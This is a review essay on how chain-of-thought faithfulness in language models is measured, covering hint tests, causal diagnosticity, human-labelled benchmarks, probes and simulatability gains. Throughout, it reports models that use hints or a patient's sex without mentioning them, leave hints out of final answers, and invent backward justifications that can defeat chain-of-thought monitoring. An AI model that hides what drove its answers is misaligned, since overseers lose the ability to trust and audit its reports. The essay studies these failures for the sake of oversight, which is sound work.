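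The same cancellation probably explains why binary scores usually did worse than continuous ones. The binary version of the test records only whether the dots change the answer. In the Rihanna example, they change it for both explanations or for neither, so the pair ties. On fact-checking with Qwen, binary scoring cut the diagnosticity of filler tokens from 0.83 to 0.50. Early answering fell from 0.76 to 0.50, perhaps because cutting the text short seldom changed the answer. Continuous scores were better for most metrics and tasks, but paraphrasing did slightly worse with them on three of the four tasks.

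Whether the filler-tokens metric comes first also depends on the setting. With the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, it scored 0.58 instead of 0.83 on fact-checking, and 0.93 instead of 0.56 on analogies. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, filler tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, and paraphrasing came first overall. That result matters because people want to check explanations that a model has written itself, but some of the labels were wrong, since the explanations for analogies and object counting often failed to reflect the edits.

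### Did the edits take hold?

All of these figures depend on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. An edited model should give the faithful explanation a lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly every pair on fact-checking. The share was next highest on multi-hop questions and object counting, and it fell below 50% on analogies.

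This makes the analogy results very hard to interpret. If the edit failed, the copy that should have lost the fact that Paris is a capital still has it. "The capital of France is Paris" may then be the real reason for its answer, even though the experiment counts it as the unfaithful explanation. A valid metric would get a low score for ranking that explanation first, so neither CC-SHAP's 0.94 nor its 0.32 is good evidence of whether the metric is valid.

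The perplexity check may be unreliable on this task. "The capital of France is Paris" is such a familiar sentence that a model might assign it lower perplexity than "Paris is a city in France" even after a successful edit. The analogy explanations also contrast the same two wordings each time. A metric that happened to score one wording higher would do so in nearly every pair, so its diagnosticity would be close to 0 or 1 regardless of the model's knowledge.

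The model's answer can show that the edit had an effect in fact-checking, but not in object counting. An unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer, so a "No" shows that the edit changed the answer. In the counting example, the answer is 2 with or without the edit, so the model could still be counting the grape and the kiwifruit as it did before the edit. Low perplexity would not rule this out, because a model can learn a new fact without using it.

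Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which edits the model's weights. These edits succeeded more often on analogies and object counting, but the success rate on fact-checking dropped by nearly 50%.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, facts in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Filler tokens, MEMIT | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
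| CC-SHAP, facts in the prompt | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, MEMIT | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The drop for filler tokens on fact-checking is unsurprising, since poor edits give poor labels. The drop on object counting is more worrying because the edits there had improved. Perhaps the metric had been detecting contradictions with the prompt, and MEMIT leaves no new facts in the prompt to contradict. CC-SHAP's score on analogies stayed low with the better edits, so failed edits probably weren't the main cause, though the fixed wording still could be. Outside fact-checking, the differences between the two editing methods were not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance when the swings are so large.

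Causal diagnosticity works only for metrics that can score an explanation supplied from outside. It doesn't work for the hint test, which requires the model to write a new chain of thought after the experimenter changes the prompt.

### What a changed answer establishes

A hint test covers only cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses hints because the source of the unfaithfulness is "planted and known". The hint's overall effect is known, but its effect on any one answer is much less certain.

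Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 50 of 100 runs with a hint that suggests B. The 20 shows how often the model can reach B unaided. If it does so no more often when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced at least 30 of the 50 answers. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, write this minimum share as

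R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6

where p₁ is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. If only six of the 50 chains mention the hint, at least 24 influenced chains left it out. But nobody can tell which 24. Any particular chain might be one of those that would have ended at B anyway, so Bürger and colleagues draw conclusions about sets of chains and not about single ones.

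Most hint tests label a single chain of thought by comparing one run with the hint and one without. Some design choices make those labels more reliable. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest wrong answers, and only questions the model first answered correctly, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model guessing among four options will often pick the hinted one by chance.

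Even when the hint did cause the switch, the changed answer doesn't show how. The hint might have shaped the written reasoning, or it might have acted on the answer directly. It might have been the main reason for the answer or merely tipped a close call. And a missing hint doesn't show that the steps in the chain are false. (Whether such chains resemble the ones that people label unfaithful is a separate question, which Angdembay and colleagues investigate.)

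### How often models mention hints

Early results made chains of thought look unreliable. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

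These two percentages are still widely quoted, but they describe old models and particular hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for the same 12 models as in the comparison of classifiers, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, 36 points above the earlier figure for nominally the same model. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Because rates can differ this much between tests, a rate means little without the details of the test.

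The type of hint also mattered a lot. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints based on a claim that the models had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Model size had no clear effect.

The result also depends on which text the experimenter reads. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. The omission may not be deliberate, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has no obvious place for a remark about the hint.

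### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain without the hint may only be incomplete, and they cite chains that failed the hint test but passed the filler-token or unlearning test. For Llama-3.2-3B, between 57% and 97% of the chains they could test passed unlearning, depending on the dataset and the hint. Some of these groups are tiny, including one where 13 of 16 chains passed. For Gemma-3-4B, at least half the chains passed in only one of the nine combinations of dataset and hint.

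Passing the unlearning test doesn't overturn a failure on the hint test. Suppose a prompt says that a professor recommended answer B, and the chain says that copper conducts electricity and concludes B without mentioning the professor. Erasing the copper fact from the model may change the answer, and so may removing the recommendation from the prompt. If both do, the chain correctly passes the unlearning test, because the model relied on the fact it states, and correctly fails the hint test, because the model also relied on the recommendation it omits.

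The choice of tests is also a little awkward. Zaman and Srivastava use the binary version of filler tokens, which scored 0.50 in their benchmark. That score doesn't support the binary version, but it doesn't show that it's invalid either, because the benchmark's pairs made ties almost inevitable. Unlearning applied only to cases where the model gave the hinted answer even without a chain of thought.

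Their data also show that the hint test can count a missing chain of thought as unfaithful, although a missing chain is a different problem from a misleading one. With the metadata hint on ARC Easy, Llama-3-8B had 1,123 chains that didn't mention the hint. Only 109 were usable for the filler-token test, largely because the others were empty or contained just repeated end markers.

The labels are noisy too. A language model judged whether each chain credited the hint, and it agreed with human annotators on 80 of 100 chains. But it was poor at identifying the rare chains that did credit the hint, which are the ones that matter, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that 16 chains credited the hint, and that the judge found five of them and wrongly marked nine others as crediting it. The overall rate is hardly affected (14 against 16), but about one in eight of the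 chains the judge marked as silent did credit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on chains that contained no hint words, and the results were much the same.

### More samples, more mentions

Their second argument is based on the rise in mentions with more samples. If n sampled chains switch to the hinted answer and c of them credit the hint, the chance that at least one of k chains does so is

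faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. From its rise to about 0.9 in some settings with the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, on the grounds that extra samples wouldn't help a model that was genuinely unfaithful.

They consider the objection that the model is sometimes faithful, and that more samples make it easier to pick out a good one. They reply that the steady rise with k doesn't fit faithfulness that occurs at random. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the mentions.

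They also point out that for the small models, the curves rose steeply for the professor's hint but stayed almost flat for hints in metadata or black squares. They argue that random mentions should produce similar growth for all three. Different starting rates seem enough to explain the gap. In the single-run test, Gemma credited the professor's hint in 17% to 20% of cases and the metadata hint in under 1%. If each sample had an independent 17% chance of a mention, sixteen samples would contain at least one 95% of the time. With a 0.5% chance, they would contain at least one only 8% of the time.

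The judge's errors also accumulate across samples. It wrongly marked about 11% of silent chains as crediting the hint. If errors are independent and occur at that rate, sixteen samples would include at least one false mention more than 80% of the time, even if the model never credited the hint. The error rate must be lower for metadata hints, or those curves would have risen too. But the judge may be especially likely to misclassify a chain that mentions the professor only in passing. Zaman and Srivastava say that false mentions matter less because their analysis concerns the chains marked as silent. This is true for the filler-token and unlearning tests but not for this one.

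### Influence through the text

The strongest part of their case concerns how an unmentioned hint has its effect. They split the effect in two by mixing questions and chains from different runs:

direct effect = p(B | question with hint, original chain) − p(B | question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(B | question, hinted chain) − p(B | question, original chain)

Suppose a model writes one chain of thought without a hint (the original chain) and another with a hint that points to answer B (the hinted chain), and the hinted chain never mentions the hint. With the original chain and no hint, the probability of B is 0.10. If adding the hint above the original chain raises it to 0.35, the hint's direct effect is 0.25. If using the hinted chain without the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30, and it comes from the text of the chain alone.

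For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and was often about as large as the direct effect. Metadata hints mostly acted directly, while black squares mostly acted through the text. One larger model, Qwen-3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with metadata hints, meaning its hinted chains made the hinted answer less likely.

These results are evidence that a chain of thought which omits a hint can still affect the model's answer, but they don't show that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. A chain that argues for B will probably raise the probability of B even if the model chose B because of the professor and then invented the argument. The better the invented argument, the larger the indirect effect should be.

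### The auditor's objection

Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be complete, but not to record every computation. When a model explains how it added 36 and 59 but leaves out the lookup table it used, they call the explanation "lossy, not false". They consider a chain that doesn't acknowledge a hint the model used to be worse, and actively misleading, because it describes a decision process the model didn't use.

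Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Internal tracing showed that the model had worked backwards, producing the 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Calling this chain of thought incomplete would be too mild, because it leaves out the hint and also presents the reasoning in the wrong direction.

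The cause of an omission may not matter much to an auditor checking whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the patient's sex is no help, whether the model was compressing its reasoning or making up a justification.

Bürger and colleagues tested almost exactly this case, using difficult diagnoses for which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain of thought, so the chain couldn't just justify an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and another clinical attribute at least 24%, but these influences almost never appeared in the chains. A model may need its chain of thought to work through the laboratory values and still be able to use the patient's sex without writing about it.

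*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues in which the hint was either a plain answer in the metadata or a rule that the model had to work through to get the answer. The models often followed the plain hint without mentioning it. They seldom followed the complicated one, and when they did, they often wrote it out, apparently because they couldn't decode it reliably otherwise. This suggests that whether a model mentions an influence depends partly on how easily it can use that influence without writing about it. Many influences that worry auditors, such as a name or an expert's opinion, are very easy to use this way.

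The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava say explicitly that they don't claim all chains of thought are faithful, only that missing hint words don't prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They accept that the hint test usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence. An auditor can use it for that purpose without deciding whether to call the result faithfulness.

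### Two models in a known order

Experimenters can also use hints to test other metrics. In a known-groups check, they test whether a metric correctly ranks groups already known to differ. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does this with two models on graduate-level science questions, using only cases in which a hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. By their judgments, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's, so a metric should rate Qwen as more faithful.

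One metric that passed measures how uncertain an outside model is about the answer after reading only the chain of thought. This uncertainty should be lower for the more faithful model. The other metrics that passed use gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the chain and in the prompt. A faithful model's answer should be more sensitive to the chain and less sensitive to the prompt.

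KL-Nec measures how far the probabilities of the answers shift when the model is prevented from looking at its chain of thought as it answers. A model that relies on its chain should show a large shift, but the result was the reverse of what was expected, with a smaller shift for Qwen. The difference was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that KL-Nec on its own can't reliably show which model is more faithful.

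The inversion shows that KL-Nec is a poor substitute for the hint test, but it doesn't show that KL-Nec fails to measure necessity. Suppose a model writes "the professor says B, so I'll go with B". If the model loses access to this sentence, the professor's hint is still in the prompt, so the model will probably still answer B. The chain disclosed the hint, but the model didn't need that sentence to reach its answer. According to the paper, a chain can satisfy one of its requirements without satisfying the others, so there is little reason to expect a measure of necessity to follow the order set by disclosure.

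The passes are also weak evidence, because a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of putting two models in the right order. The large number of questions shows that the two models differ on each metric, but they come from different developers and differ in size, training and probably writing style, any of which could explain the results. Testing a dozen models would allow a rank correlation instead of a single comparison, but the experimenter would need a trustworthy order for all twelve. In Young's comparison of classifiers, the order of the models changed with the choice of classifier.

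## Human labels and prediction of behaviour as yardsticks

Planted ground truth exists only for models and prompts that an experimenter has prepared. Some researchers check metrics on ordinary chains of thought by comparing the scores with labels from human readers. Others test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

The main objection to human labels comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that readers can't see a model's computation and so grade plausibility instead. In their example, a judge gets a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

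### What readers can tell from the text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify which sentences of a chain of thought influence later ones. They used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one.

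Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question gave four earlier sentences and asked which one, if removed, would change a particular later sentence. It also showed what the later sentence would change to. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right about 40% of the time.

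One of the questions makes this result look less damning. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". One option states the length of each sprint, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that filler sentence changes what the model writes next, while removing the stated length changes nothing, presumably because the problem also gives it. A reader who picked the stated length got the question wrong but may have been right about where the information came from.

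The experiment shows that people can't predict the results of deletions, which is a narrower failing than misunderstanding the reasoning. It still matters for human labels, because an annotator who says that a step had no effect on the answer is making a similar prediction.

### FaithCoT-Bench

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, although they accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning. They treat visible signs of unfaithfulness as a practical substitute.

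The chains came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were logic puzzles from LogiQA, questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, algebra problems from AQuA, and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Bio). Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 chains.

The annotators' instructions were to read the question, the chain of thought and the final answer, and then choose "faithful", "unfaithful" or "uncertain". A chain could contain errors and still count as faithful if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning. It counted as unfaithful if it justified an answer chosen beforehand, or if its steps had gaps, contradictions or no real connection to the answer. The annotators had no access to the model's internals and did not test what happened when the text changed.

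They also recorded the signs behind each "unfaithful" label. The most common was a skipped step (24%), followed by an explanation that argued for the chosen option and neglected the others (20%). Both are faults in an argument, but if a model jumps to a conclusion, a chain that makes the same jump may describe its reasoning accurately.

Some labels are hard to understand even as judgements of the text. In one published example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. According to the chain, the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and its meaning has stayed the same, so it never stood for anything. This is correct and looks consistent, but the annotators called it unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without an explanation.

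The two annotators' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the dataset. They first labelled the chains separately, then discussed the ones on which they disagreed or felt unsure, then checked each other's labels until they reached consensus, and discarded any cases they couldn't resolve. This process almost guarantees a high κ. The κ from the first round would better measure whether two independent readers judge the chains the same way.

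### Which detectors matched the labels

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors with these labels. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, for the detectors that ran on all of them:

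| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole chain | 62 |
| Language model judging each step for errors | 55 |
| Adding mistakes | 45 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 34 |
| Random guesses | 32 |

The whole-chain judge had the best F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations. It also beat the judge that looked for errors in single steps, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that a reasoning error isn't the same as unfaithfulness.

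The language-model judges had an advantage, though, because the benchmark's prompt defines unfaithfulness much as the annotators' instructions do, as justification after the fact or a chain with gaps and contradictions. The judges and the annotators read the same text and applied nearly the same rules. Their agreement shows that a language model can apply those rules about as people do, but both could be wrong in the same way about the model that wrote the chain. Early answering and the other tests that alter the chain use evidence that no annotator saw, so they were less likely to agree with the annotators.

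The whole-chain judge did worse on the stronger models. On TruthfulQA its F1 was 76 for Qwen and about 50 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that better models write more deceptive chains. Part of the drop may also come from F1, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common unfaithful chains are. Flagging chains by coin flip gives an F1 of 44 if 40% of them are unfaithful, but only 17 if 10% are.

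### Wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues went back to the benchmark's labels and compared the detectors with a much cruder signal, whether the model's answer was wrong. Their version of the data had 1,303 chains with a full label:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

The annotators called 45% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with correct answers. A detector could therefore match these labels quite well by spotting wrong answers, without detecting unfaithfulness.

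One of the metrics they tested was the step-removal score. For a question x, a chain c with T steps and the model's answer a, it is

score = (1/T) × Σ | p(a | x, c) − p(a | x, c without step i) |, summed over i = 1 to T

A high score means the answer depends on many of the steps, which is supposed to indicate a faithful chain. Another metric, prefix instability, measures how much the probabilities of the answers shift each time the model reads one more step. A further measure counts the steps that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps, according to a model trained to recognise when one text implies another.

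Finally, they had GPT-4o-mini score each chain for unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. They gave it the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer. They wrote a single prompt in advance and didn't tune it.

In the AUROCs below, the unfaithful chains are the positive cases:

| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
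| Low prefix instability | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Many unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Many steps of any kind | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Wrong answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge scored all 1,303 chains. The other rows cover the 633 chains, all from Llama and Qwen, for which every metric was available. On the same chains, the judge still beat the wrong-answer signal by about 0.08.

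The step-removal score pointed the wrong way. If we reverse it, so that a high score counts as suspicious, its AUROC becomes 0.651, which is still no better than checking whether the answer is wrong. (That check requires the correct answer, so it isn't a detector that anyone could use in practice.)

Splitting the chains by correctness removes the shortcut, because the answers in each group are then all right or all wrong. Among correct answers, the reversed step-removal score reached 0.667, and the count of unsupported steps reached 0.626. The second result seems to mostly reflect chain length, since the share of unsupported steps did no better than chance. Among wrong answers, none of the algorithmic metrics was detectably better than chance, but the uncertainty intervals extend to about 0.6, so there could still be a weak signal.

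The judge also did worse on wrong answers, but the drop varied by subject. On algebra, its AUROC was 0.905 for correct answers and 0.880 for wrong ones. On logic puzzles, it fell from 0.799 to 0.624. Perhaps the judge could check the algebra line by line but had to rely more on its impression of the other chains. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model might do considerably better.

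### Why an honest chain can score low

Angdembay and colleagues attribute the reversed step-removal score to what a model can do without its chain. Suppose one model can solve a problem easily and writes an honest three-step solution. It gives its answer a probability of 0.96 with the full chain, and 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94 when each step is removed in turn. Another model can't solve the problem, and its chain is a made-up argument for the answer. It gives the answer a probability of 0.90 with the full chain, but only 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 when each step is removed in turn.

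honest chain: (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.02

made-up chain: (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.40

The first model works out the missing step again, so the metric scores its faithful chain as if the answer didn't depend on it. The second model can't work out the missing step, so its unfaithful chain gets a high score. Early answering has the same problem on easy science questions.

The average scores fit the first half of this account. Faithful chains with correct answers averaged 0.230. The other three groups had similar averages, at 0.371 for faithful chains with wrong answers, 0.397 for unfaithful chains with wrong answers, and 0.405 for unfaithful chains with correct answers.

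The second half is less convincing. If a model settles on an answer before it writes the chain, it should be able to reach the same answer when a step is missing. Lanham and colleagues designed their tests around this expectation. The score may instead mainly reflect how confident the model is. An unsure model easily changes its answer when text is removed, and it may also write the kind of shaky argument that annotators call unfaithful. This would explain why all three of the other groups score high, even if the unfaithful chains aren't rationalisations.

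Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal without human labels. They took problems that a model first got wrong but then got right after a hint, kept the chains that didn't mention the hint, and compared them with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They point out that this confirms their mechanism more than it confirms the human labels. The honest chains all came from problems the model could already solve, so low scores were expected.

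### Did the annotators see the answers?

The link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness may come from the annotators' judgments rather than from the models. The instruction sheet doesn't say that annotators received the correct answers, but experts could often work them out, and knowing that an answer is wrong may make its reasoning look worse. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could plausibly see whether answers were right, and accept that this could explain part of the link.

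They offer three replies. The difference between correct and wrong answers remains when they use the benchmark's simple faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of the four-way code that combines faithfulness with correctness. The reversed step-removal score also appears in the hint experiment, where there are no annotators and every answer is correct. A probe of Llama's internal activity partly separated faithful from unfaithful wrong answers (AUROC 0.67), which the algorithmic metrics had failed to do.

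The first reply doesn't help much, because both labels come from the same annotation effort and agree on 95.7% of the chains. If knowledge of the answer influenced one, it probably influenced the other. The hint experiment is better evidence, but only for the reversal, and it can't show that unfaithful reasoning is really more common when models are wrong. The probe shows that the labels correspond to something inside Llama, which could be faithfulness or whatever makes a chain look unconvincing. A classifier given only the text found no signal, which is some evidence against the second possibility.

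The labels had two further problems. The benchmark's documentation swapped the four-way codes for correct and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues noticed this by comparing the codes with the models' stored answers, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. The labels were unaffected, but anyone who had relied on the documentation would have mixed up the two groups.

The labels also changed between releases. In the original paper's data, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the later release. The number of unfaithful chains with correct answers fell from 185 to 107, even though the dataset grew by 120 chains. So at least 78 chains lost that label or left the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a κ above 0.8. With the original counts, the wrong-answer signal would have had an AUROC of about 0.64 instead of 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues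 accept that the 69% depends on the release and rely more on the difference in detection between correct and wrong answers. But they couldn't check that difference on the old labels because they couldn't recover them.

### Do constructed examples resemble labelled ones?

Human labels are scarce, so researchers often construct unfaithful chains instead. Angdembay and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, they gave a model the correct answer and told it to write a convincing justification. The second was the hint experiment. In both cases, they trained probes to tell the constructed chains from honest solutions, then tested the probes on the human-labelled chains.

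Probes recognised the instructed justifications within their own dataset better than chance in all seven models tested, with AUROCs of up to 0.81. But the probes didn't transfer to the human labels. In Llama, their AUROC averaged 0.431 across layers on wrong answers and 0.557 on correct ones, and neither was significantly better than chance.

Probes trained on the hint chains transferred in some settings. With maths problems as the source, Llama's probes averaged 0.616 on wrong answers, which was significant, but Qwen's averaged 0.484. With logic puzzles as the source, only Qwen's probes transferred, at 0.553. A probe that read only the question didn't transfer, so the difficulty of the problems probably doesn't explain Llama's result.

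The successful transfer was to wrong answers, which is odd because every hint chain ends in a correct answer. The hint labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of the "hint-dependent" problems when it tried again without the hint, so the hint may have made no difference on many of them.

Angdembay and colleagues conclude that instructed justifications, the cleanest construction, were the worst stand-in for real unfaithfulness. This is a good reason not to train detectors only on them. But such detectors often fail to transfer anyway. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) found that every existing detector they tested lost at least 0.15 of AUROC when the subject, the model or the language changed. The conclusion also treats the human labels as the standard. An instructed justification does start from a known answer, whereas an annotator can only suspect that a chain does, so when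 the two disagree, the labels could be wrong.

### Predicting the model instead of judging it

A different yardstick avoids asking anyone whether an explanation is faithful. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts how the model would answer a related question. The observer then sees the model's explanation and predicts again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

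without explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

with explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the observer, x the original question, y the model's answer to it, e the explanation and x′ the related question. If ŷ₂ matches the model's real answer more often than ŷ₁ does, the explanation carried useful information about the model.

Using a new question makes it harder for an explanation to reveal the answer. Such leaks are probably why leakage-adjusted simulatability failed Sia and colleagues' test.

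Jacovi and Goldberg warned against a superficially similar test, which judges a model's explanations by how well people do a task with the model's help. They imagined a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at the task, even though the heat map does not reflect the model's reasoning. In a prediction test, by contrast, the observer has to match the model's own answers, including its mistakes.

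The observer can be a person or another language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats such an observer's ability to predict a model's behaviour as a special case of faithfulness. An explanation's usefulness for prediction seems to differ from its plausibility. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were didn't correlate with how well they helped to predict the model's behaviour.

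### A positive result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They did so partly because hint tests no longer work on the best models. According to the paper, hints rarely change newer models' answers, which leaves few cases to examine, and Anthropic dropped the hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

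The yes-or-no questions came from seven datasets. In six of them, the model reads a profile and predicts, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave the company. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For the profile datasets, each related question was another real profile that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. This avoids the strange inputs that inserting or deleting words produces. There were 7,000 question pairs in total, and five language models served as observers.

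Their metric, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, which gives an NSG of 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

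Every model had a positive NSG overall, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall from 100%. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached 78%, while its explanations achieved 36%.

These gains could come from any sensible explanation, not just a faithful one. If an explanation says that the patient's age was decisive, an observer may predict better simply because age matters in heart disease. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

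| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations always did better than those borrowed from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't work out from their answers. The advantage is statistically solid but small, since borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Some borrowed explanations may be accurate, because two models can rely on the same features for the same reasons. Still, only 2 to 4 of the 30 points of NSG clearly depend on a model describing itself.

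When the model's answer stayed the same on the related question, the observers often predicted a change, but explanations reduced this error. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, made it in 35% of such cases without the explanation and in 18% with it. Mayne and colleagues see this as explanations correcting errors and bringing the measured accuracy closer to true faithfulness. But an observer might also have made fewer of these errors if told only that the model seldom changes its answer. The two strongest observers made fewer such errors to begin with, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

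### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it, which happened in 5% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and hit the men again, although its stated principle implied that it would let the car continue.

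That example is clearly unfaithful, but the 5% to 15% may include less serious cases. The definition only requires all five observers to be wrong after reading the explanation. Some of them may already have been wrong before reading it, in which case the explanation failed to help them but didn't mislead them.

The average also hides some negative results. On the moral dilemmas, mean NSG was only 6%, and explanations from all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG was −30%.

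*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit at all in a different setting. Across five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't improve predictions. After training, the models' explanations helped weak observers and hurt strong ones, apparently because they made confident, specific claims that were often false. The paper suggests that the different tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues. If so, a positive NSG on yes-or-no questions about patients and employees may not carry over to other uses. (*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) turns prediction into a training goal, which raises separate problems.)

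### What prediction can miss

A false explanation can still predict a model's behaviour perfectly. An observer who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying digits would correctly predict its answer to 37 + 59. The prediction test can detect that such an account is false only if the real method and the described one give different answers to some question in the test.

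Mohammad and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention, but only one uses the chain of thought to reach its answer, no detector that relies on those responses can tell them apart. This matters to someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer, but not to someone who only wants to predict what it will do next.

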